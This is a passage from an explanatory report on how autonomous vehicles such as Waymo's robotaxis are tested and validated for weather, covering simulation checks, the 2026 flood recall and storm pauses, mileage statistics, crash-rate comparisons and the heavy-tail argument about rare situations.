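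Road tests also depend on what weather occurs. Waymo began work in Denver in September 2025, partly to gain experience of winter, and the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. About a dozen vehicles mapped the streets for five months under human supervision and drove in very little snow. Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, told Westword that the mild winter didn't matter much, because the whole fleet benefits from what each vehicle learns, including in snowstorms in Minneapolis.

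Her argument is stronger for snowflakes, which scatter laser light in much the same way in both cities, than for steep streets, local ploughing and the snowbanks at pick-up points, which vary. Karp said that Waymo was still working on pick-up points around snowbanks, among other problems. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that Waymo needed "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before it carried paying passengers there.

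Mileage can also overstate the variety of weather a fleet has driven in. If twelve vehicles drive through the same snowstorm for eight hours, they collect 96 hours of data, but only for one range of temperatures and one snow-clearing operation. A company should therefore report the number of separate storms along with the miles.

In 2025 David Margines, a Waymo product director, said the company had "not yet validated" its system for fully driverless operation in snow. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 and was still testing in snow that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The launch therefore isn't evidence that the vehicles can handle a Denver winter.

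The Finnish company Sensible 4 chose to automate an easier service, a slow shuttle bus that runs fixed routes in all weather. It tested driverless vehicles on snowy roads in Lapland and presented the shuttle, called the Gacha, in 2019. The Gacha's software located the vehicle by matching lidar scans to a three-dimensional map, so it didn't need lane markings, which snow often hides. Snowbanks still change the shape of a street, but a shuttle can drive the same few kilometres hundreds of times in one winter, so testers can see how well the software works as the banks grow. The results apply mainly to that route, and a taxi service covering a whole city would need testing on many more streets.

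### Rerunning and inventing storms in simulation

Simulation lets a team repeat a drive through one rainy junction thousands of times. The simplest form is to replay a log, which is a recording of the sensor data from a real drive, and compare the new software's decisions with the old version's. The log captures real raindrops, glare and sensor noise. However, the replay is no longer accurate once the new software acts differently. If it brakes at 3 m/s² where the old version kept a constant speed, the vehicle should be 6 m further back after two seconds, but the recording still shows the view from the old position. The recorded driver behind doesn't react to the braking either.

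A closed-loop simulator recalculates the scene after every action. It moves the vehicle according to a model of its tyres and brakes, lets simulated road users respond, and generates what the sensors would pick up next. To save computing time, engineers can skip simulating the sensors and give the planning software a list of nearby objects. This is adequate for testing how the vehicle merges into traffic, but it is a poor test of driving in fog, where the main difficulty is detecting objects, unless the engineers delete or distort some of the objects on the list.

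Generative world models instead produce the sensor data with neural networks trained on recorded driving, which predict the next moments of a scene from the current moment and the vehicle's actions. An engineer can use them to simulate a familiar street in weather that no test vehicle has encountered there. In its post, Waymo shows a snow-covered Bourbon Street in New Orleans as an example of its simulations, and says that such work prepares its system for events like the city's "once-in-100-year snow".

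A world model can generate convincing images while getting the physics wrong. Images barely show friction, for example, and most vehicles in the training data stop on roads with good grip. The model might therefore show a taxi stopping on ice within 32 m when it would need 105 m. Engineers can reduce this risk by calculating the vehicle's motion separately and using the model only to generate sensor data, which still need checking.

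### Checking a simulator against recorded driving

Engineers validate a simulator by checking how well it reproduces recorded drives. They need recordings that weren't used to build or tune it, for the same reason that a model shouldn't be tested on images it was trained on.

Engineers usually check the parts of a simulator first. To check the vehicle model, they repeat a track test in simulation with the same speed, friction and brake commands, and compare the stopping distances. An error matters more if the simulated vehicle stops too early, because the simulator then misses collisions that would happen on the road. To check the sensor model, they recreate a recorded scene and run the same perception software on the real and simulated data. Comparing the detections is more useful than comparing the images by eye. If the software detects a real pedestrian in rain at 40 m and the simulated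 one at 55 m, the simulated rain interferes too little with detection, however realistic it looks. To check simulated traffic, engineers compare speeds, gaps between vehicles and the frequency of hard braking with those in recordings of real traffic.

A simulator also has to get the combined result of many runs right. In an invented example, a company's vehicle braked late in 20 of 200 recorded approaches to a junction in rain. If the company recreates all 200 in the simulator with the same software version, the vehicle should brake late in about 20 of them.

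| | Late braking in simulation | No late braking in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking on the road | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No late braking on the road | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

Braking was late in 10% of the real approaches and 10.5% of the simulated ones, but often not in the same approaches. The simulator missed eight of the 20 real failures and added nine that hadn't happened. It would therefore give a good estimate of the overall rate at this junction, but a team that used it to choose what to repair would spend nearly half its effort on the nine false failures.

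Some disagreement between simulated and real runs is unavoidable, because a real vehicle may not brake late every time it meets the same situation. Engineers can measure this variation by repeating runs on a track. A simulator is good enough for a given purpose if its results differ from the real runs about as little as the real runs differ from one another.

Validation covers a simulator only in conditions like those in the recordings. A simulator that reproduces 200 approaches on wet asphalt may be badly wrong about a flooded underpass. Still water can reflect a lidar pulse away from the sensor, so the surface may return no echo, or a false one that appears to come from below the road. Muddy water hides the road from cameras, so the vehicle has to estimate the depth from kerbs, other cars or an elevation map. Companies have few recordings of such scenes because they try to avoid driving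 through floodwater.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

An incident in San Antonio, Texas, showed that Waymo's vehicles could detect floodwater and still drive into it. On 20 April 2026 an empty vehicle reached a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Salado Creek carried it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). WPXI adds that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The recall report's chronology starts on 20 April and doesn't mention the earlier case.

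According to the report, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water. The space for the cause is blank. The Next Web attributed the failure to the lack of a hard-stop condition for water in the vehicle's path, which fits the description, but Waymo did not report this. Speed may have made the decision harder. On wet asphalt, the taxi from the earlier examples needs about 50 m to stop from 40 mph, compared with about 21 m from 25 mph. A vehicle that stops on a fast road also risks being hit from behind.

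This was a failure of reliability, because Waymo's own rules allowed the vehicle to drive on that road in that weather. It was also a failure of resilience, because the vehicle slowed down, which is a reasonable first response to a hazard, but still drove into the water. The perception software seems to have worked well enough, so the vehicle would have passed a test that scored only whether the system detected water. A test of the whole vehicle that combined standing water with different speed limits could have caught the defect.

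Waymo restricted its operations the same day. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, all those in vehicles equipped to run without a driver. The documents give different dates for the filing: 30 April in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), 6 May on the form itself, and 1 May in the agency's acknowledgement.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the vehicles' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. The form describes no change to what a vehicle does once it encounters floodwater. In its 11 May acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

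For Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists a more complete remedy, which combines operational limits with software that recognises the zones better and slows the vehicle when it may be inside one. Even this remedy needs testing on the road, since California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after repeated construction-zone incidents. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published a final remedy for the flood recall by late November.

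### Atlanta and the limits of weather alerts

On 20 May, a month after the restrictions began, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, reports that it was stuck for about an hour. Waymo said that the vehicle "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which doesn't make clear whether the software or the water stopped it. Alvarez and others report that it entered the water.

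Waymo said the road had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert about possible flash floods. The company uses these alerts to plan its operations, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The explanation is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the remedy, because a restriction that starts with an official alert can't protect a vehicle from water that arrives before the alert. An intense storm can flood a low road within minutes, while an alert covers a much larger area and forecasters need enough evidence to issue it.

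The vehicle's behaviour in water is a question of robustness here, because the restrictions were supposed to keep vehicles away from such conditions. The control meant to enforce them also failed or didn't apply. If the road had a low speed limit, Waymo's restrictions for higher-speed roads may not have covered it.

Testers could check such a control against records of past flash floods by noting when each road became impassable and calculating how long before or after that the restriction would have started. Suppose the official alert came before the water in 85 of 100 past floods. A control that relied on alerts alone would have left vehicles exposed in the other 15. Preventing that would have required an earlier warning from rain gauges, cameras or the vehicles themselves.

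On 21 May Waymo announced that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been closed since late April. The pause later included Nashville, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

### Stopped on the streets of San Francisco

In San Francisco that autumn, vehicles mostly failed in the opposite way, by stopping and staying where they were. Infobae reported that the city centre received 58.7 mm of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918 and close to the average of 66 mm for all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of vehicles on the road, but it kept the service open.

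At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo vehicle stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a resident who complained that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. At a junction on Fell Street, a passenger waited through half an hour of failed attempts before remote staff moved her vehicle to the right-hand lane. Another passenger said his had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. The mayor counted at least five stranded Waymos. The company suspended the service at around 11 and resumed it the next morning.

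These vehicles did better than the one in San Antonio at the first step of resilience, since there are no reports that floodwater carried any of them away. They did worse at degrading safely, because a stopped vehicle can be a hazard, as Waymo's were during the city's power cut in December 2025. They also did badly at returning to normal function, because several needed outside help at about the same time. The passenger who couldn't reach support guessed that too many others were calling.

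A company that tests one vehicle at a time can easily miss the delays that occur when several stranded vehicles need the same remote worker. If the worker needs six minutes to free each vehicle, the last of five vehicles stranded at once waits half an hour, compared with six minutes for a single vehicle. A useful test of a fleet therefore strands several vehicles at once and measures how long the last one takes to clear the road.

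Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from human-driven cars stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city that morning. Far more people than robotaxis were driving, so comparing Waymo's record with human drivers' would require knowing how many vehicles of each kind reached deep water and how many got past it.

### Driving into water or blocking the junction

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the vehicles as "seemingly unable (or unwilling) to drive through water". Waymo would have had reason to make its vehicles more cautious after San Antonio, but it hasn't said whether it did so between April and November. The change in behaviour may have come from different roads and depths rather than new software. Either way, the two cities show that a designer has to weigh the risks of too little caution around water against those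 of too much.

Let q be the probability that the water ahead is too deep, D the harm from driving into water that is too deep, and S the harm from stopping in the lane. Driving on has an expected harm of q × D, so stopping is better when

q > S ÷ D.

If a designer sets the harm from deep water (D) at 100 and the harm from blocking a quiet street (S) at 2, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 2%. If stopping would block the last passable lane of a main road, with fire engines in the queue, S might be 10 and the limit 10%. If the chance is 5%, the vehicle should therefore stop on the quiet street but drive on along the main road. Many people would find the second decision hard to accept with a passenger on board, which is a reason to raise D.

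Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better depth estimates reduce both. A vehicle may also be able to turn round, wait at the kerb or take a street on higher ground, all of which do less harm than driving into the water or blocking the lane. Faster remote help also lowers S, because the harm from a blocked lane grows with every minute, so cautious software disrupts other road users less.

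A tester could use a shallow basin on a closed track to measure how a vehicle balances the risk of entering deep water against the risk of stopping unnecessarily. The vehicle would approach water between 5 and 50 cm deep at several speeds, and the water would be muddy enough to hide the road surface. The results should include how often the vehicle entered water that was too deep, how often it refused water that other cars could cross, and how often it left the lane clear after it stopped. Reporting only the first figure would favour a vehicle that stopped at every puddle.

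### Whether staying off the road is enough

When the next storm approached, Waymo avoided the choice by closing its San Francisco Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons as forecasts of heavy storms, unusually high tides and official safety advice. Waymo had also paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 after an official flash-flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported, but this time it acted before the weather became severe.

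"Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, adding that the pause would help keep the streets clear for emergency crews. This is a good defence of the decision, because city officials were asking residents to avoid unnecessary journeys and no passenger could be stranded in a flooded junction while the service was closed. Five days earlier, Waymo had also shown that it couldn't reliably move its vehicles out of the way quickly.

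How much service a company loses through such caution depends on the forecast. By the time the pause began, the forecast was for weaker rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The tides still flooded parts of the city, and on 24 November the water reached its highest November level in more than 40 years, as The Straits Times' *'King tide' waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026) reported. Nobody knows how many vehicles would have got stuck if Waymo had kept operating, so the pause provides no evidence about whether its driving has improved.

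Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, accepted the earlier pause in May as the right short-term response. In the long term, he told TTNews, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather", because the rest of the world has to function in it too. When a large robotaxi fleet shuts down, all its passengers need another way to travel at once, whereas a private car left at home for a day inconveniences one household. In a city that had come to depend on the fleet, losing the service would be most disruptive during a storm.

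Smith expected Waymo to need more data from such situations, probably from supervised or manual driving. Test drivers could collect some of it at the edges of flooded areas while the passenger service stayed closed. Until Waymo has tested a permanent fix, closing the service early seems safer than relying on the vehicles to detect unsafe water.

The share of trips that an operator refuses over a year can be small even if the service closes in most storms. If a city has 100 hours of heavy rain in a year and the service closes for 80 of them, the service is open for 99% of the year but for only 20% of the heavy rain.

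## How much testing shows that failures are rare

A taxi service that closes in most storms drives few miles in heavy rain, so a long record without crashes may provide almost no evidence that it is safe in those conditions. Statistical methods can show how much evidence a record provides, overall and for a single condition. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hypothetical taxi completes 100 trips without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a taxi that fails on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row without failing. If the probability of failure on each trip is p and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

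The tester wants the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run. By convention, that is the rate at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a system completes n trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean trips and about 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the team needs nearly 60% more trips to claim the same bound as with no failures. Two failures raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

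### Driving 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to miles. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

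A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A good fleet could still easily fail the test, which is to drive that distance without a death. The chance of passing is 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed to estimate a failure rate when failures do occur. The relative uncertainty in the estimate is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, where x is the number of failures, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

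| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

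The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their vehicles safe before release by test driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, focused tests and pilot studies.

Fleets have since grown far larger than the one RAND imagined. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its total three months earlier was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so it added about 50 million miles in a quarter. RAND's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

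Waymo's fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely distinguish the fleet from human drivers. The national rate also includes motorcycles, heavy lorries and freeways, which makes it a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

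### Few miles in rare conditions

The rule of three also works for a single condition if n counts only the miles driven in that condition. The table applies it to an invented fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash. The last column shows how far the fleet would have to drive, with the same mix of conditions and still no serious crash, to bring the bound down to 0.21 per million miles. That is Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers in its cities are in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone.

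| Condition | Share of miles | Miles driven | Upper bound, per million miles | Total miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100 million | 0.03 | 14 million |
| Rain | 10% | 10 million | 0.3 | 143 million |
| Dawn or dusk | 5% | 5 million | 0.6 | 286 million |
| Snow | 0.5% | 500,000 | 6 | 2.9 billion |
| Snow at night | 0.1% | 100,000 | 30 | 14 billion |

The fleet's overall record is excellent, but the upper bound on its serious crash rate in snow is nearly 30 times the human average. If its actual rate in snow were 20 times that average, the fleet would still have a 12% chance of driving 500,000 snowy miles without a serious crash.

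Poor performance in snow would barely affect the overall crash rate. With 0.5% of the miles in snow, a crash rate ten times higher in snow than elsewhere would raise the overall rate by less than 5%.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes even less snow than this example. The company says that the cities in the comparison have no appreciable snowfall, and it opened in Denver after the data end. Its winter programme covered tens of thousands of snowy miles. If the total was 50,000 miles with no serious crashes, the upper bound would be 60 serious crashes per million miles. A developer can tighten this bound by sending more vehicles to snowy places, or by simulating rare situations more often than they occur and correcting for that afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

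### Comparisons with human drivers

The evidence in favour of Waymo's vehicles is strong for driving as a whole. The table below shows the company's results to June 2026. Waymo gives its 95% confidence intervals in charts. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from its published figures using its method for crash rates, which treats crashes as independent rare events. The intervals also treat the human benchmark as exact.

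| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate because it assumes that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference.

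The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. The most recent of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside check of Waymo's crash record in July 2026. Companies must report much smaller bumps than human drivers usually do, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million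 miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

The interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance variation in the 64 crashes. The researchers' judgments add more uncertainty. If they had counted 30% more of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 59%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

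Driverless vehicles are often empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure and makes their injury figures hard to compare with those of human-driven vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Jang attributed to this about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that hurt someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to believe that the vehicles crash less, but it doesn't correct the injury figures for empty vehicles.

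Neither Waymo nor IIHS gives separate crash rates for rain, darkness or low sun. Waymo argues that comparing driving in the same places accounts for many differences in conditions. It also says that the human mileage data are annual averages, which can't be divided by time of day. Storm closures remove some of the worst hours from Waymo's record but not from the human one, though this bias is probably small on average. If storms account for 1% of human driving and double the crash rate, they raise the human benchmark by 1%.

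The company could publish its own crash rates in dry weather, rain, daylight and darkness even without comparable human rates for each condition. Those figures would show how much worse its vehicles do when conditions change.

### The dawn and dusk result

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) separates crashes by light and weather but has no data on miles driven. It matches each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location and on the same type of road, controlling for day of the week and time of day. It then compares the two groups to find features that were more common in one of them.

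They measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when a feature is equally common in both groups. The ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79), 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78), and 0.34 for rain (0.20 to 0.58).

Abdel-Aty and Ding describe the first result as a crash probability 5.25 times higher for automated vehicles. The design can't show that, because it compares crashes with other crashes rather than with miles driven. Suppose both groups drive the same distance at the same hours. Human drivers have 400 crashes, 20 of them at dusk, while automated vehicles have 80, 16 of them at dusk. The odds ratio is (16 ÷ 64) ÷ (20 ÷ 380), or 4.75, even though the automated vehicles have 20% fewer crashes at dusk and 83% fewer at other times. That difference would be a serious lack of robustness, but not a fivefold risk. Similarly, the low odds ratio for rain could mean that the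 vehicles handle rain well or that their operators kept them out of it.

The dawn and dusk figure probably depends on very few crashes. The wider dataset has 2,100 crashes, including some of cars with driver assistance and some in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. Of these, 3.5% happened at dawn or dusk, and the same share of the 548 matched crashes would be about 19. The share among human drivers was higher, at 4.9%, so the raw figures show the opposite of the matched result. Matching on time of day makes that result harder to interpret, because light at a given place depends almost entirely on the hour and the date. The remaining difference could come from the season, or from companies and police officers labelling twilight differently.

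Newer evidence casts doubt on the turning result. In November 2026, Jang compared the mix of crash types in driverless operation with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large in driverless operation as in human driving. Jang warns that the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes on their conditions and grouped all turns together. Jang also used a language model to sort the crash descriptions by type, and it was right in only 74% of the cases that could be checked against official records. Waymo's figures, which do use mileage, support Jang on this point, with 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections compared with the 404 expected from the human benchmark.

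The same kind of comparison could settle the question about dawn and dusk. If 5% of Waymo's 271 million miles were driven in those hours, its vehicles would have about 9 injury crashes then at their average rate, and about 48 at 5.25 times that rate. Waymo knows when and where each trip took place, but its published mileage files divide the miles only by location.

### Updates and shared causes

All these calculations assume that one unchanging system drove the miles, but Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It points out that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the record would make each part too small for firm conclusions. Even so, an update can introduce a new fault.

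Suppose a company replaces its software every 10 million miles. If only the current version's miles count, a record with no serious crashes puts an upper bound of 0.3 per million miles on the serious crash rate, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21. The company would never have enough miles to show that the version on the road was better than human drivers. Regression tests, which rerun old scenarios on new software, provide other evidence that an update hasn't made the software worse.

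The calculations also assume that failures on different miles are independent. The bound still holds if some miles are riskier than others, as long as future driving has the same mix. But it may not hold when failures share a cause. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, and one storm can strand several at once, as happened in San Francisco.

Suppose the 500,000 snowy miles came from 20 storms of 25,000 miles each, and that the type of snow determines whether the whole fleet copes. The company then has 20 independent trials rather than 500,000. If it sees no failures, up to 14% of storms could still be of a type that the vehicles can't handle, according to the exact form of the rule of three. In reality, miles driven in the same storm are neither fully independent nor certain to have the same result, because the vehicles meet different streets and traffic. Engineers can estimate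 how strongly failures cluster by comparing results between storms, but only with data from enough storms.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Discarding all earlier miles after an update seems too strict, because most updates change only part of the software. Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep some of them. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each crash rate is before the new data arrive, and revises it as miles accumulate. If the analyst treats all rates as equally likely at the start, m miles without a crash give a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 ÷ m, as in the rule of three. A prior that draws on earlier versions gives a lower figure.

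One simple method counts each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. With no crashes in m₀ old miles and m₁ new ones, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (w × m₀ + m₁).

An old version might have driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, and a new version 10 million. If w is 0, the old miles don't count, and the upper bound on the new version's serious crash rate is 0.30 per million miles. A w of only 0.05 lowers the bound to 0.20, just under the human benchmark, and a w of 0.5 lowers it to 0.05. The conclusion therefore depends on w, which the analyst can't determine from the crash-free miles. The analyst has to justify w by showing how much of the software changed, how similar the roads and weather are, and how much performance shifted after past updates.

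This kind of discount suits gradual change better than a sudden new fault, which the analyst can account for by including its possibility in the prior. Suppose the old version's serious crash rate was 0.02 per million miles, and engineers put the chance that an update has introduced a fault at 1%. After 10 million clean miles, the probability of a fault that raises the rate to 1 per million falls below one in a million. For a milder fault that raises the rate to 0.1 per million, the probability falls only to 0.45%. If the fault raises the rate to 1 per million only in snow, and 0.5% of the miles are snowy, the probability is still 0.95%.

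More elaborate models estimate the differences between versions from the data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes one for insurers, who have to set a price before a fleet has much of a record in a new city. The model starts from an average crash rate and multiplies it by factors for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. In a simplified form, the weight that a city's own record receives is

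Z = N × τ² ÷ (N × τ² + 1),

where N is the number of crashes in that record and τ measures how much cities differ. The rest of the weight goes to the shared average. Applied to software versions with τ at 0.5, the formula gives a version with 4 crashes a weight of one half and a version with 36 crashes a weight of 0.9. It is an approximation for moderate counts, so it doesn't suit outcomes as rare as deaths.

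With τ at 0.5, about two-thirds of versions have crash rates within a factor of 1.65 of the average, and a tenfold increase is almost impossible. An insurer pricing thousands of minor claims may accept that assumption, but a safety engineer has more reason to question it because an update might cause a sudden large increase. Jang first tried a standard, looser prior, but chose a tighter one because the predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. The narrower predictions therefore come partly from the prior rather than from the miles driven.

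Jang tested the model on 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles of driving in four metropolitan areas. Sharing evidence between cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone, which supports the general approach. The model compares cities by features such as road layout, population density and past crashes, and Jang uses the model to estimate crash rates for Miami, Boston and Denver. It accounts for weather separately, using the share of operating hours in rain or fog. The four cities' records don't show how snow changes the crash rate, so the estimates for Boston and Denver rely on an assumption about its effect.

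## Searching for situations nobody has listed

Snow is a known gap in Waymo's record, which the company can fill by driving in snowy cities. But it can't plan a trip to collect evidence about a situation nobody has thought of. Testers can still estimate how often such situations will occur, and can look for them in several ways before a vehicle encounters one with passengers on board.

### Why surprises are hard to anticipate

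In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, mentions stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to jet fighters. Few drivers will ever see one, but a fleet that covers millions of miles encounters many such oddities. Each type is probably too rare to appear in the training data, even though oddities as a whole may be common.

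Other surprises are ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the taxi should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the taxi has to wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are related. A list of 1,000 ordinary objects and circumstances has about 166 million combinations of three, so nobody can review them all.

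People are also poor judges of which situations an AI system will handle badly. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones, where such clothing is common.

Even a complete list would go out of date. Shared electric scooters hardly existed in American cities in 2016 but were common in some of them by 2018. Koopman adds local customs and events, such as students running from the bus across a busy road just before lectures start.

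### The heavy-tail argument

Developers often fix the cause of a surprise, then keep driving until the next one. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asked how much this approach would improve a vehicle over a billion miles of testing if it started with one unsafe surprise per million miles. He compared a case with 100 types of surprise to one with 100,000 much rarer types. The table gives the expected results if every fix works, and adds a mixed case.

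| Types of surprise | Types seen in 1 billion miles | Types seen exactly once | Miles per surprise after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each once per 100 million miles | 100 | 0 | over 20 billion |
| 100,000, each once per 100 billion miles | 995 | 990 | 1.01 million |
| 50 of the first kind and 50,000 of the second | 548 | 495 | 2.02 million |

In the second world, engineers repair nearly a thousand defects and the vehicle is only 1% better, because 99% of the types have yet to appear. Koopman calls this a heavy-tail ceiling. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that simply driving, failing and fixing might never make vehicles acceptably safe, so they also need a way to detect surprises. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough unknown hazards to be highly confident about the remaining risk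 might cost more than any company can afford, even if all the available evidence suggests that the vehicle is safe enough.

The argument assumes that each type of surprise needs its own fix. If one fix works in many situations, as a better estimate of water depth would at thousands of flooded streets, the ceiling is higher than the table suggests. Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's vehicles learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from systems that learn the whole driving task in one piece, though he calls this speculation.

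Total risk can be low even when the tail is heavy. Koopman's figure of one unsafe surprise per million miles is illustrative. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles suggest that most of the surprises its vehicles have met so far did little harm, perhaps because slowing down is a reasonable response to many of them.

### Whether surprises are distributed that way

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides, and the evidence since then is indirect. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that one simple curve, a shifted power law, describes the random variation in how both human-driven and automated vehicles behave, especially at the rare extremes. Under a power law, extreme values become rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. This supports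 the idea of heavy tails in general, but it concerns extreme values of familiar quantities, such as unusually hard braking, rather than new types of situation, such as a stop sign for jet fighters.

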